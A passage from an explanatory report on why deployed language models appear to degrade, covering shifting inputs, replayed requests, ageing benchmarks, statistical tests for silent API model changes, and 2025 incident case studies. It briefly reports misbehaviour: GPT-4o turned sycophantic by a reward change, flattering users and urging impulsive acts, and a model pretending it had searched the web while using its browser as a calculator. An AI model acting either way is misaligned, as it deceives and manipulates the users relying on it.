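The slightly earlier *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in performance among several shifts, but the analyst has to know which variables cause which. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has declined unacceptably, and then which variables could explain the decline. This matters because a hospital model whose average accuracy falls only from 85% to 83% may have become much worse for a few patients. *TRACE* (2026) covers cases where one model replaces another. It has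 separate terms for the change of model and the shift in inputs, but these terms bound the change in error without dividing it exactly.

In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests first for changed composition, then for changed inputs, and attributes whatever remains to the model. Attributing the remainder this way is risky for a language model, because it also includes any change in difficulty that the analyst didn't measure.

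All these comparisons depend on overlap between old and new inputs. Suppose the new traffic is 40% easy tasks, 40% hard tasks and 20% tasks in a programming language that was absent from the old traffic. The system still solves 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, but only 40% of the new ones, so its score falls from 78% to 64%. If the old system would also have solved 40% of the new tasks, changed inputs explain all 14 points. If it would have solved 80%, changed inputs explain six points and the system's decline explains the other eight. The old records contain no attempts at such tasks, so they can't show which is true. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on estimating the results of decisions from old data, describes the bias caused by such gaps as irreducible.

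A small overlap helps little. If a type made up 1% of 500 old tasks and makes up 20% of the new ones, five old results must represent a fifth of the current work. At 50% accuracy, chance variation in those five results alone gives the estimated score a standard error of 4.5 points. Cai and colleagues avoid such extreme weights by giving little weight to inputs that are rare in either period, but their middle comparison then includes little of the new work, which may be what customers are complaining about.

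A classifier that reads whole requests could use the dates and news in them to tell March from April. It would then find almost no overlap between the two months, even if people were asking for the same things. An analyst can avoid this by applying the method to chosen features, such as subject, length and difficulty, instead of the full input.

### Replaying stored requests

An investigator who has kept the old requests can avoid most of this estimation by running them again on today's system. If the old snapshot is still available, today's requests can go to it as well. For the agent whose score fell from 78% to 68%, the full set of results would be:

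| | Old system | Today's system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old requests** | 78% | 76% |
| **Today's requests** | 70% | 68% |

Changing the system lowers the score by two points whichever requests the investigator uses, and changing the requests lowers it by eight. Each row is a paired comparison, so McNemar's test applies. The lack of overlap no longer matters, because the old snapshot can attempt the new kinds of task. An old snapshot restores only the old weights, so the investigator also needs the old prompts, settings and harness to reproduce the old system.

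A replay can itself distort the result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a newer OpenAI model write another. They wanted to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, rather than measure its capability, but the sources of error are similar. In one kind of misbehaviour, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later observed 35.2.

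To find out why, they replayed the new model's own conversations on the new model. Any difference from its live record had to come from the replay setup. Then they compared this with the replay of older conversations, which isolated the effect of changed inputs. The setup caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An investigator can run the same check by first replaying today's requests on today's system. If that doesn't reproduce the 68%, the other replayed scores aren't safe to compare with live ones.

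Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 internal coding sessions. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time with these resources and 11.6% without them, where guessing would give 50%. Running the commands on a stored copy of the code is safer for measuring capability, because a convincing simulated response can still be wrong and could make a failed repair appear to work.

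Stored requests also cover only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who had allowed it, and left out business customers and conversations with file attachments. A drop that affects only uploaded spreadsheets would not appear in such a replay.

Old requests lose their relevance too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 on recent models. The results predicted many current rates of misbehaviour surprisingly well, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, which rarely appear in those old chats. A score on old requests can therefore stay steady while the system gets worse at the work customers now send.

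### Users who adapt

The mix of tasks depends partly on how well the system works, because customers change what they ask for as its quality changes. The programming company Cursor found in its own data that highly complex requests grew, after a lag, when models improved. Work on architecture (the overall structure of a program) rose by 52%, while work on visual interfaces rose by 15%.

A shift toward harder tasks can make a better system look worse. Suppose an agent improves from 90% to 92% on easy tasks and from 50% to 56% on hard ones, and customers respond by raising the share of hard tasks from 30% to 60%. The live score falls from 78% to 70.4%. With the old mix, it would have risen to 81.2%.

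A live score can also rise while the agent gets worse, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on the score as an alarm. If the agent's success rate falls to 85% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, and customers shift to easier work until only a tenth of tasks are hard, the overall score rises to 80.5% despite the decline on both types. In January, Anthropic (2026) pointed to this kind of selection when it explained why Claude's success in real use looked much better than on a fixed set of tasks. One outside benchmark put the model's success rate at 50% for tasks that take a person two hours. In the company's own data, success fell to 50% only at about 3.5 hours through the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai. People tend to bring tasks they expect to work, and they can break long tasks into steps and correct the model along the way.

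Adaptation can also make the work easier. Between November and February, the average schooling needed to understand requests on Claude.ai fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.9 years, as casual users arrived and coding moved to the API. A company that looked at only Claude.ai or only the API could mistake this migration for a change in the model.

### Tests that age and tests that change

A frozen model gets the same score on a fixed test with a fixed answer key, however outdated the facts become. Outdated facts can change the score once the model, the key or the retrieved material changes. Suppose 30 questions in a test of 500 have outdated official answers, and a new model snapshot gives the current answer to 15 of them where the old one gave the outdated answer. The score falls by three percentage points because the key marks those 15 current answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini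 gave a current answer that the key marked wrong on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the test.

Retrieved documents can cause the opposite error. One of the five tests supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the small model Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 points more often than they matched the official answers. With the passages, they matched the official answers 12.2 points more often than current facts. A deployed system that retrieves text from an old company handbook may likewise give last year's answer, and a new model won't fix that.

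Some publishers replace questions regularly so that models can't learn the answers in training. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record scores, describes how LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month. If a model keeps scoring 80% on the remaining five-sixths but gets 62% on the new questions, its total falls to 77%. Reporting the retained questions separately shows that the drop comes from the new ones. Running the old snapshot on the new questions then shows whether they are harder for it too.

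Removing leaked questions can also lower a score without any loss of ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' ordinary scores with scores that exclude the benefit of leaked examples. On DROP, a reading test, the score of the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls from 70.06% to 63.69% if a question counts as leaked when the model can reproduce it, and to 67.99% under another definition. In such a case the earlier score overstated what the model could do, and anyone who relied on it should lower their estimate.

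A replacement benchmark usually differs in other ways. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a move to SWE-Bench Pro, partly because solutions to the older benchmark had entered training data. OpenAI had also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct work. Leaked solutions raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so the gap between a model's results on the two benchmarks can't measure either effect separately.

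Comparing several models helps show whether scores fell because the old questions had leaked or because the new ones are harder. Harder questions should lower the scores of most models, while leaks should cause the largest fall in models trained after the old questions became public. *Test of Time* (2025) describes a related check, which compares a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends. The two groups need to be equally difficult, and the best way to test this is to give both to an older model that could have seen neither.

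## Testing whether the served model has changed

When changed inputs don't explain a drop, the service may be responding differently to the same prompts. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the service gave response y to prompt x before the drop, and Q(y | x) the probability that it gives that response now. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt. An investigator samples responses from each period and tests whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

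The earlier sample can come from an old evaluation, if the evaluator also saved the prompts and settings. For an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, the investigator can instead generate a reference sample at any time by running a copy on trusted machines. Only the developer can do this with a closed model, so customers need to start collecting responses before anything goes wrong.

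### Version records and aliases

The easiest evidence to get is a record of which model answered. Every request specifies a model, and the response usually has a field with the name of the model that produced it. Some names refer to one fixed snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

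That example comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which surveyed the public records of nine model developers and seven companies that host other developers' models. All nine developers offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. An undated name can also refer to a fixed snapshot rather than an alias, and Anthropic has used undated names this way since its Claude 4.6 models.

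A customer who has logged the model name returned with every response can easily spot when an alias has moved to a new snapshot. If the provider still offers the old snapshot, the customer can request it by name and run the two side by side. Even a versioned name can start to return another model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, a replacement it documented.

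A record that shows no change is weaker evidence. The provider fills in the model field, and Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets customers verify it. The field also leaves out most of the served system, so it can stay the same while the provider changes the system prompt, the classifiers or the numerical precision. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, publishes the precision at which it serves each model. Another host, Replicate, has the best build identifier in the survey. It labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes when they do. Users of chat apps have the least information, because none of the seven developers that run both an app and an API discloses which snapshot the app uses.

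Even a dated snapshot can behave differently a year later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 answered the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026, from prompt files that were identical to the byte. It favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect in 2026 was about four-fifths as large. Every 2026 response listed the requested snapshot in its model field. The 2025 run did not save that field, so only the code that sent the requests shows which model was requested. Facchini suspects that OpenAI changed how it serves the model, but leaves the cause open.

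### Comparing two samples of text

If nothing has changed, an old response to a prompt should resemble a new response as closely as it resembles another old one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a test based on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let k be a measure of how alike two responses are. If y and y′ are old responses to a prompt and z and z′ are new ones, then

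MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over random draws. The measure that worked best counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

Suppose the service used to answer a prompt with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and now answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new answers match with probability 0.52, and an old answer matches a new one with probability 0.56. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service had not changed, all three probabilities would be equal and the discrepancy would be zero.

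The discrepancy between real samples is never exactly zero, so the investigator needs to know how large a discrepancy could arise by chance. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the old and new responses, then shuffling them into two random groups and recalculating the discrepancy, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one.

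Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models that they had quantised or watermarked (made to produce text with a hidden statistical pattern). With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, its median power was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they then tested four of Meta's Llama models across 31 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Hosts commonly run these models at full or 16-bit precision, so the test flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of the model at both precisions. It flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

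The 77.4% figure applies when the investigator can see individual tokens. Many services return only finished text, so the test must compare characters instead, which makes it weaker. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it still detected a 4-bit version in every trial, but an 8-bit version in only 7% of trials, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same weakness. They also trained classifiers to distinguish quantised models' text from the originals', but these did no better than guessing.

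Faults that affect only some requests are harder still to detect. The discrepancy is the square of a distance, so if a share ε of responses comes from a different model, the discrepancy is proportional to ε². When 20% of responses are affected, it is only 4% of what it would be if all were. This fits Cai and colleagues' results with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The test often detected a quantised version that gave all the answers, but when that version gave only a fifth of them, the test's power fell to about the false alarm rate. The routing error at Anthropic in 2025 affected less than a fifth of one model's requests even in its worst hour.

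### Comparing with a trusted copy

An investigator with a local copy of the weights can also use the probabilities that the copy gives to each token. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test around this. It sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to the local copy 100 times. It then scores every response by how far down the copy's list of probable tokens its words fall. Next, it finds where the service's response ranks among the 100 local ones:

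r = (number of local responses with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service runs the same model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a compressed model that tends to choose words the original finds less likely, the values will bunch towards the top. A standard test for uneven spread, the Cramér–von Mises test, gives the p-value.

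Zhu and colleagues compared the ranking test with a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, allowing each 100 requests to the service. They scored each test by averaging its power over shares of replaced responses from none to all. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the ranking test scored from 0.39 to 0.64 and the discrepancy test from 0.21 to 0.63. Neither worked on 8-bit versions, where no score exceeded 0.16. Both easily detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, scoring above 0.75.

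Formatting differences are also less likely to cause false positives in the ranking test. A model hosted by Hugging Face dropped the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. The discrepancy test flagged the endpoint in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the researchers restored the space. The ranking test flagged it in 19% of trials without that correction.

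### Detecting a change from one token

A sampled token gives little information about the model's probabilities. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 48%, an investigator who sees only the chosen tokens needs almost 10,000 responses from before the change, and as many from after it, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its most likely tokens, which show the change almost directly.

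Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that a single output token could be enough. Their method sends the letter "x" as the whole prompt and asks for one token, together with the log probabilities of the top few candidates. Rounding and server traffic make these numbers fluctuate, so the method repeats the request, typically ten times in each period, and averages. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of different tokens that appear, the test statistic is

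S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

A permutation test then gives the p-value. The log probabilities describe the model's output at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the service uses to choose tokens. Random sampling therefore adds no noise, but the method can't detect a change in the temperature setting.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

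Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a test of accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the maximum mean discrepancy test scored 0.670. The lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Log probability tracking is clearly cheaper, though. At the prices the researchers used for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sampling hourly for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the maximum mean discrepancy test.

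The method also detected much smaller changes than the other two. It could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. The smallest share of removed weights it could reliably detect was about one in a thousand, compared with one in sixteen for the algebra test and one in two for the discrepancy test. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the weights much less, was hard for all three methods to detect. The benchmark contained no quantised models, changed system prompts or routing faults, so the AUC figures don't show how well the tests detect those.

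Many services don't return log probabilities. In a survey of OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 23% of working endpoints did. New restrictions can also affect tests that keep costs low by requesting only a few output tokens. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. They call these border inputs. If the two tokens' scores differ by Δ, the higher-scoring one has a probability, relative to the other, of

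p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

With an exact tie, p is 50% at any temperature T. Suppose a tiny change to the model then moves the gap from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, p rises only to 50.25%, which is very hard to detect. At T = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one. An ordinary prompt would not reveal such a change at this temperature, because moving the gap from 2.00 to 1.99 leaves p at almost exactly 100%.

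The method first sends hundreds or thousands of one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It then samples each border input 50 times to record how often each answer appears. A later check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the proportions with those recorded earlier. A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the test averages over the five prompts.

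On a set of altered models like the earlier one, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, close to log probability tracking. The discrepancy test reached 0.61 at that cost, but 0.88 with the temperature set to zero and a larger budget of $67 a year. The 0.670 in the earlier comparison was therefore partly due to the settings.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the figure is weak evidence about the most expensive models. Some current models also lack the controls that the method needs. Facchini reports that Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't accept a temperature setting and that users can't turn off thinking in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. If a service hides the thinking, as Amazon does for two OpenAI models it hosts, the customer never sees the first token the model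 produced.

### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. This may surprise customers who choose an open model because its published weights stay the same, but a host can still quantise those weights, change the software around them or replace the model.

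Most of the endpoints in the study served open models, which accounts for part of the 34, but the rates also differed. OpenAI and xAI, which served their own models, had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of tracking across their 33 endpoints. The other eight providers had 36 in about 33 years.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A value of 1.0 means the tokens became more or less probable by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The study therefore counted only large shifts, although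 the method can detect much smaller ones in the laboratory. It found no suspected changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but it could have missed small ones.

The study of border inputs followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The one confirmed change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that providers should always disclose changes to models or infrastructure, even small ones, so that customers can check the effect on their own uses.

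Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, compares the meaning of responses as well as their wording. It sends 800 short requests and converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then calculates the energy distance between old responses X and new responses Y:

D = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two embeddings. The formula works like the maximum mean discrepancy, but it uses distances between responses instead of similarities. The system sums D over all its prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

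Stability Monitor repeats this every few hours. It limits the false alarms that come with repeated testing by combining the results into an e-value, a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it. In Leshin and colleagues' trials on a local server, it detected each change of model family, version, serving software or precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it flagged a change at Parasail, a commercial host, which confirmed that a failed machine had forced it to switch hardware providers.

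### Choosing a test

| Test | Access it needs | Responses per check | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Text | 250 | 8-bit versions, faults in a small share of requests |
| Ranking against a local copy | Text and the published weights | 100, plus 10,000 local ones | 8-bit versions |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | Temperature changes, anything after the first token |
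| Border inputs | Text, temperature zero, a visible first token | 15 | Anything after the first token |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Small temperature changes |

The choice of test also depends on what counts as a change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes two problems: a provider may secretly substitute another model, or behaviour may change at an endpoint where the provider considers the model to be the same. Detecting a substitution calls for a test that ignores harmless differences in serving. *KBF* (2026), for example, uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trial, with no false alarms in 16 controls.

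Such tests can miss the cause of a drop because they ignore some differences. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) treats a new temperature, an added system prompt and 8-bit weights as benign, but any of these could cause a drop. Whether a test flags these changes also depends on the measure it uses. In the paper's results, a score from a neural network rarely flagged them, while a score based on the model's own probabilities flagged a changed temperature in every session.

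*API-TAIL* (2026) uses the pattern of unusual responses to distinguish a change of settings from occasional substitution of another model. A change of settings shifts all the responses slightly, whereas occasional substitution leaves most of them normal but makes a few very unlikely under the claimed model. An investigator can look for this second pattern when a fault seems to come and go.

An outside investigator should read the provider's terms of service before testing, because six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses about competing products.

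### Why a detected change may not explain the drop

The differences these tests detect can be improvements or have no clear effect on the score, as Kübler and colleagues found with one 8-bit model. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also flag many updates that no customer would notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which Chauvin and colleagues think was a superficial change to the tokenizer.

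Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, the discrepancy between two versions of a model accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Some pairs had very different outputs but similar scores, often because both versions failed nearly every problem in different ways. A large discrepancy is therefore a reason to run a paired accuracy test on the old and new versions, if both are still available.

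Detecting a change does not identify its cause. New weights, lower precision, different hardware and an edited system prompt can all shift the same probabilities, so distinguishing a change in the weights from a serving fault requires other evidence.

Timing can help connect a change to a drop, depending on how often the endpoint changes anyway. The endpoints in the 2025 study averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year. If changes came at random at that rate, about 7% of months would contain at least one, so a change in the same month as a drop would be suggestive but could easily be a coincidence. At Fireworks AI, where endpoints averaged 2.2 changes a year, the figure would be 17%. If the investigator can date both the change and the drop to the same day, the chance of coincidence at the average rate falls to about 0.2%. Timing doesn't help when an endpoint changes almost constantly, as Kimi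 K2 did on DeepInfra in November 2025, when nearly every check by Leshin and colleagues registered a change.

### What a negative result leaves open

A test can detect only changes that affect the model's responses to the test's prompts. When Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at Fireworks AI, the endpoint passed when asked to continue Wikipedia passages but failed on programming problems and general instructions, which also called for longer responses. The same model at Groq failed only on the programming problems.

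Tests that use short prompts can miss several kinds of change. A coding agent may send tens of thousands of tokens in one request, and a provider may handle such requests on separate servers that a prompt of just "x" would never reach. A test that checks only one output token can't detect a model that starts its answer as before but stops too early. These tests also won't reveal limits that apply only to certain topics, because a single letter or a passage about a British bank doesn't trigger a classifier for biology or cybersecurity.

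Tests through the API also miss changes in the product around the model. In the Claude Code episode of 2026, the causes were in the default effort level, the harness and the product's system prompt, and the API was unaffected. A daily API test could have found no change throughout the month of complaints. Such a result is still useful because investigators can then focus on the product.

A test can miss a rare fault by chance. If 1% of requests go to a faulty server, ten test requests will all miss it about 90% of the time. With 800 requests, about eight should reach it, but those eight may not shift the overall distribution enough to trigger an alarm.

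The best way to narrow these gaps is to replay stored requests of the kind now failing through the same product and account, including the system prompt and the long record of earlier steps. The maximum mean discrepancy works on any set of prompts, so it can compare the new responses with the saved ones. An agent's later requests depend on its earlier actions, but comparing only the next response after a fixed record of steps avoids that problem.

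All these tests assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send them to the genuine model, so Zhu and colleagues use ordinary conversations. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments a stronger safeguard, though they work only if the provider agrees to install them. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which code and weights they are running. In Cai and colleagues' trial with 64 simultaneous requests, they reduced the server's output by less than 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%.

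## Telling changed weights from a serving fault

When a service starts responding differently, two of the main possible causes are new weights and a fault in the machines that run the old ones. The developer has to retrain the model or restore an earlier snapshot if new weights caused the change, but if the machines are faulty, the model itself may be as capable as before.

### How further training lowers a score

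Developers usually update a model by training it further. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The model uses the same weights for every task, so training that improves one quality can damage another.

In April 2025, a training update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

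Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone. But if user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training now favours flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics and coding, had generally looked good before the launch, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update therefore made the model's behaviour worse with no reported loss of skill, and it would have lowered scores only on tests where agreeing with the user is a mistake.

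Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An outsider who saw the behaviour improve on Sunday night could have wrongly blamed the original prompt, when the edit was only compensating for the new weights.

### Three serving faults at once

Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 came from the serving stack. The company offers Claude through its own API and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives these dates:

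| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

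The routing error sent some short requests to servers Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token input limit. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests, and two days later the share peaked at 16% for an hour.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Suppose a coding task takes 20 requests and 16% of requests go to the wrong server. If each request were routed independently, 97% of tasks would include at least one bad response. If each task stays with its first server, 16% of tasks get only bad responses and the rest get none. Some users will then complain bitterly while others see nothing wrong, as happened here. An investigator should start a new session for each trial, because 50 trials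 in one session might all reach the same server.

The corrupted tokens came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Anthropic (2025) gives the example of a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. Code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier notice in which the company dated the problem in Opus 4.1 to a 56.5-hour window and blamed a rollout of the serving stack. Engineers ended the problem by undoing that rollout.

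The compiler fault was the hardest to understand. To pick Claude's next token, the server keeps the most probable candidates until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them. The model is spread over dozens of chips, so ranking the candidates takes time. Anthropic used a fast method called approximate top-k, which was meant to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPUs, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token.

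If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% and the server loses the first, the chances of the other two rise to 60% and 40%. The server then outputs a token that had a probability of 6% or less, even though the model may have calculated the probabilities correctly.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They traced this to a mismatch in precision: the model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit. In 16-bit form, a probability of 0.900 becomes about 0.898. If one step finds a maximum of 0.900 and the next compares it with the rounded value, the most probable token falls below the maximum and is dropped. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing the mismatch to improve accuracy.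 Removing it exposed the bug in approximate top-k and made the output worse.

Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which showed that the fault was below the level of the model. Anthropic switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

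### How Anthropic found the faults, and why its tests missed them

Complaints grew through late August and led Anthropic to open an investigation, which uncovered all three bugs. Anthropic said in its status notice that detailed user reports helped isolate them. Engineers first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and then recognised it in complaints about Opus 3. They could never reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

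Small average effects are hard to detect with benchmarks. Suppose a task succeeds 80% of the time on the right server and 40% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of tasks go to the wrong server, the overall score falls by about 0.3 points. With a flip rate of 12%, detecting that drop would take roughly 70,000 questions. In the worst hour, the score would fall by 6.4 points. A test of 500 questions could easily detect that, but only if it ran during that hour and went through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

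Claude also tended to recover from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a corrupted line of code may notice and fix it, so the benchmark counts a success even though a user would have seen the garbled text. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

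Besides better benchmarks, unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, could have helped. InfoQ quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of them and pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results for someone to read. A unit test could check that the selection step always keeps the most probable token. It would need no benchmark questions, but it would have to run at the batch sizes that trigger the bug.

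### Signs that separate the two

A serving fault tends to affect only particular machines. Misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's API, but never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Once a rollout is complete, new weights should have much the same effect wherever the provider runs them. A customer who can reach the same snapshot through two platforms can run the same tasks on both, and a large gap between the scores points to a serving fault.

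The effect of new weights lasts until someone replaces them, while a serving fault may vary with traffic, region or request length. Stray Thai characters in English prose suggest a serving fault in token selection, because training strongly discourages them. A fluent but sycophantic answer is consistent with changed weights, because training on a badly chosen reward would produce it.

Each of these signs has exceptions. A developer may release new weights to a tenth of its users first, and complaints will then look as patchy as those about a routing fault. A mistake in a configuration file that every server loads affects all requests equally and persists until someone corrects it. The most common exception is quantisation, which compresses the model. A host that quantises a model usually does so for every request and leaves it that way.

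### What quantisation does to different tasks

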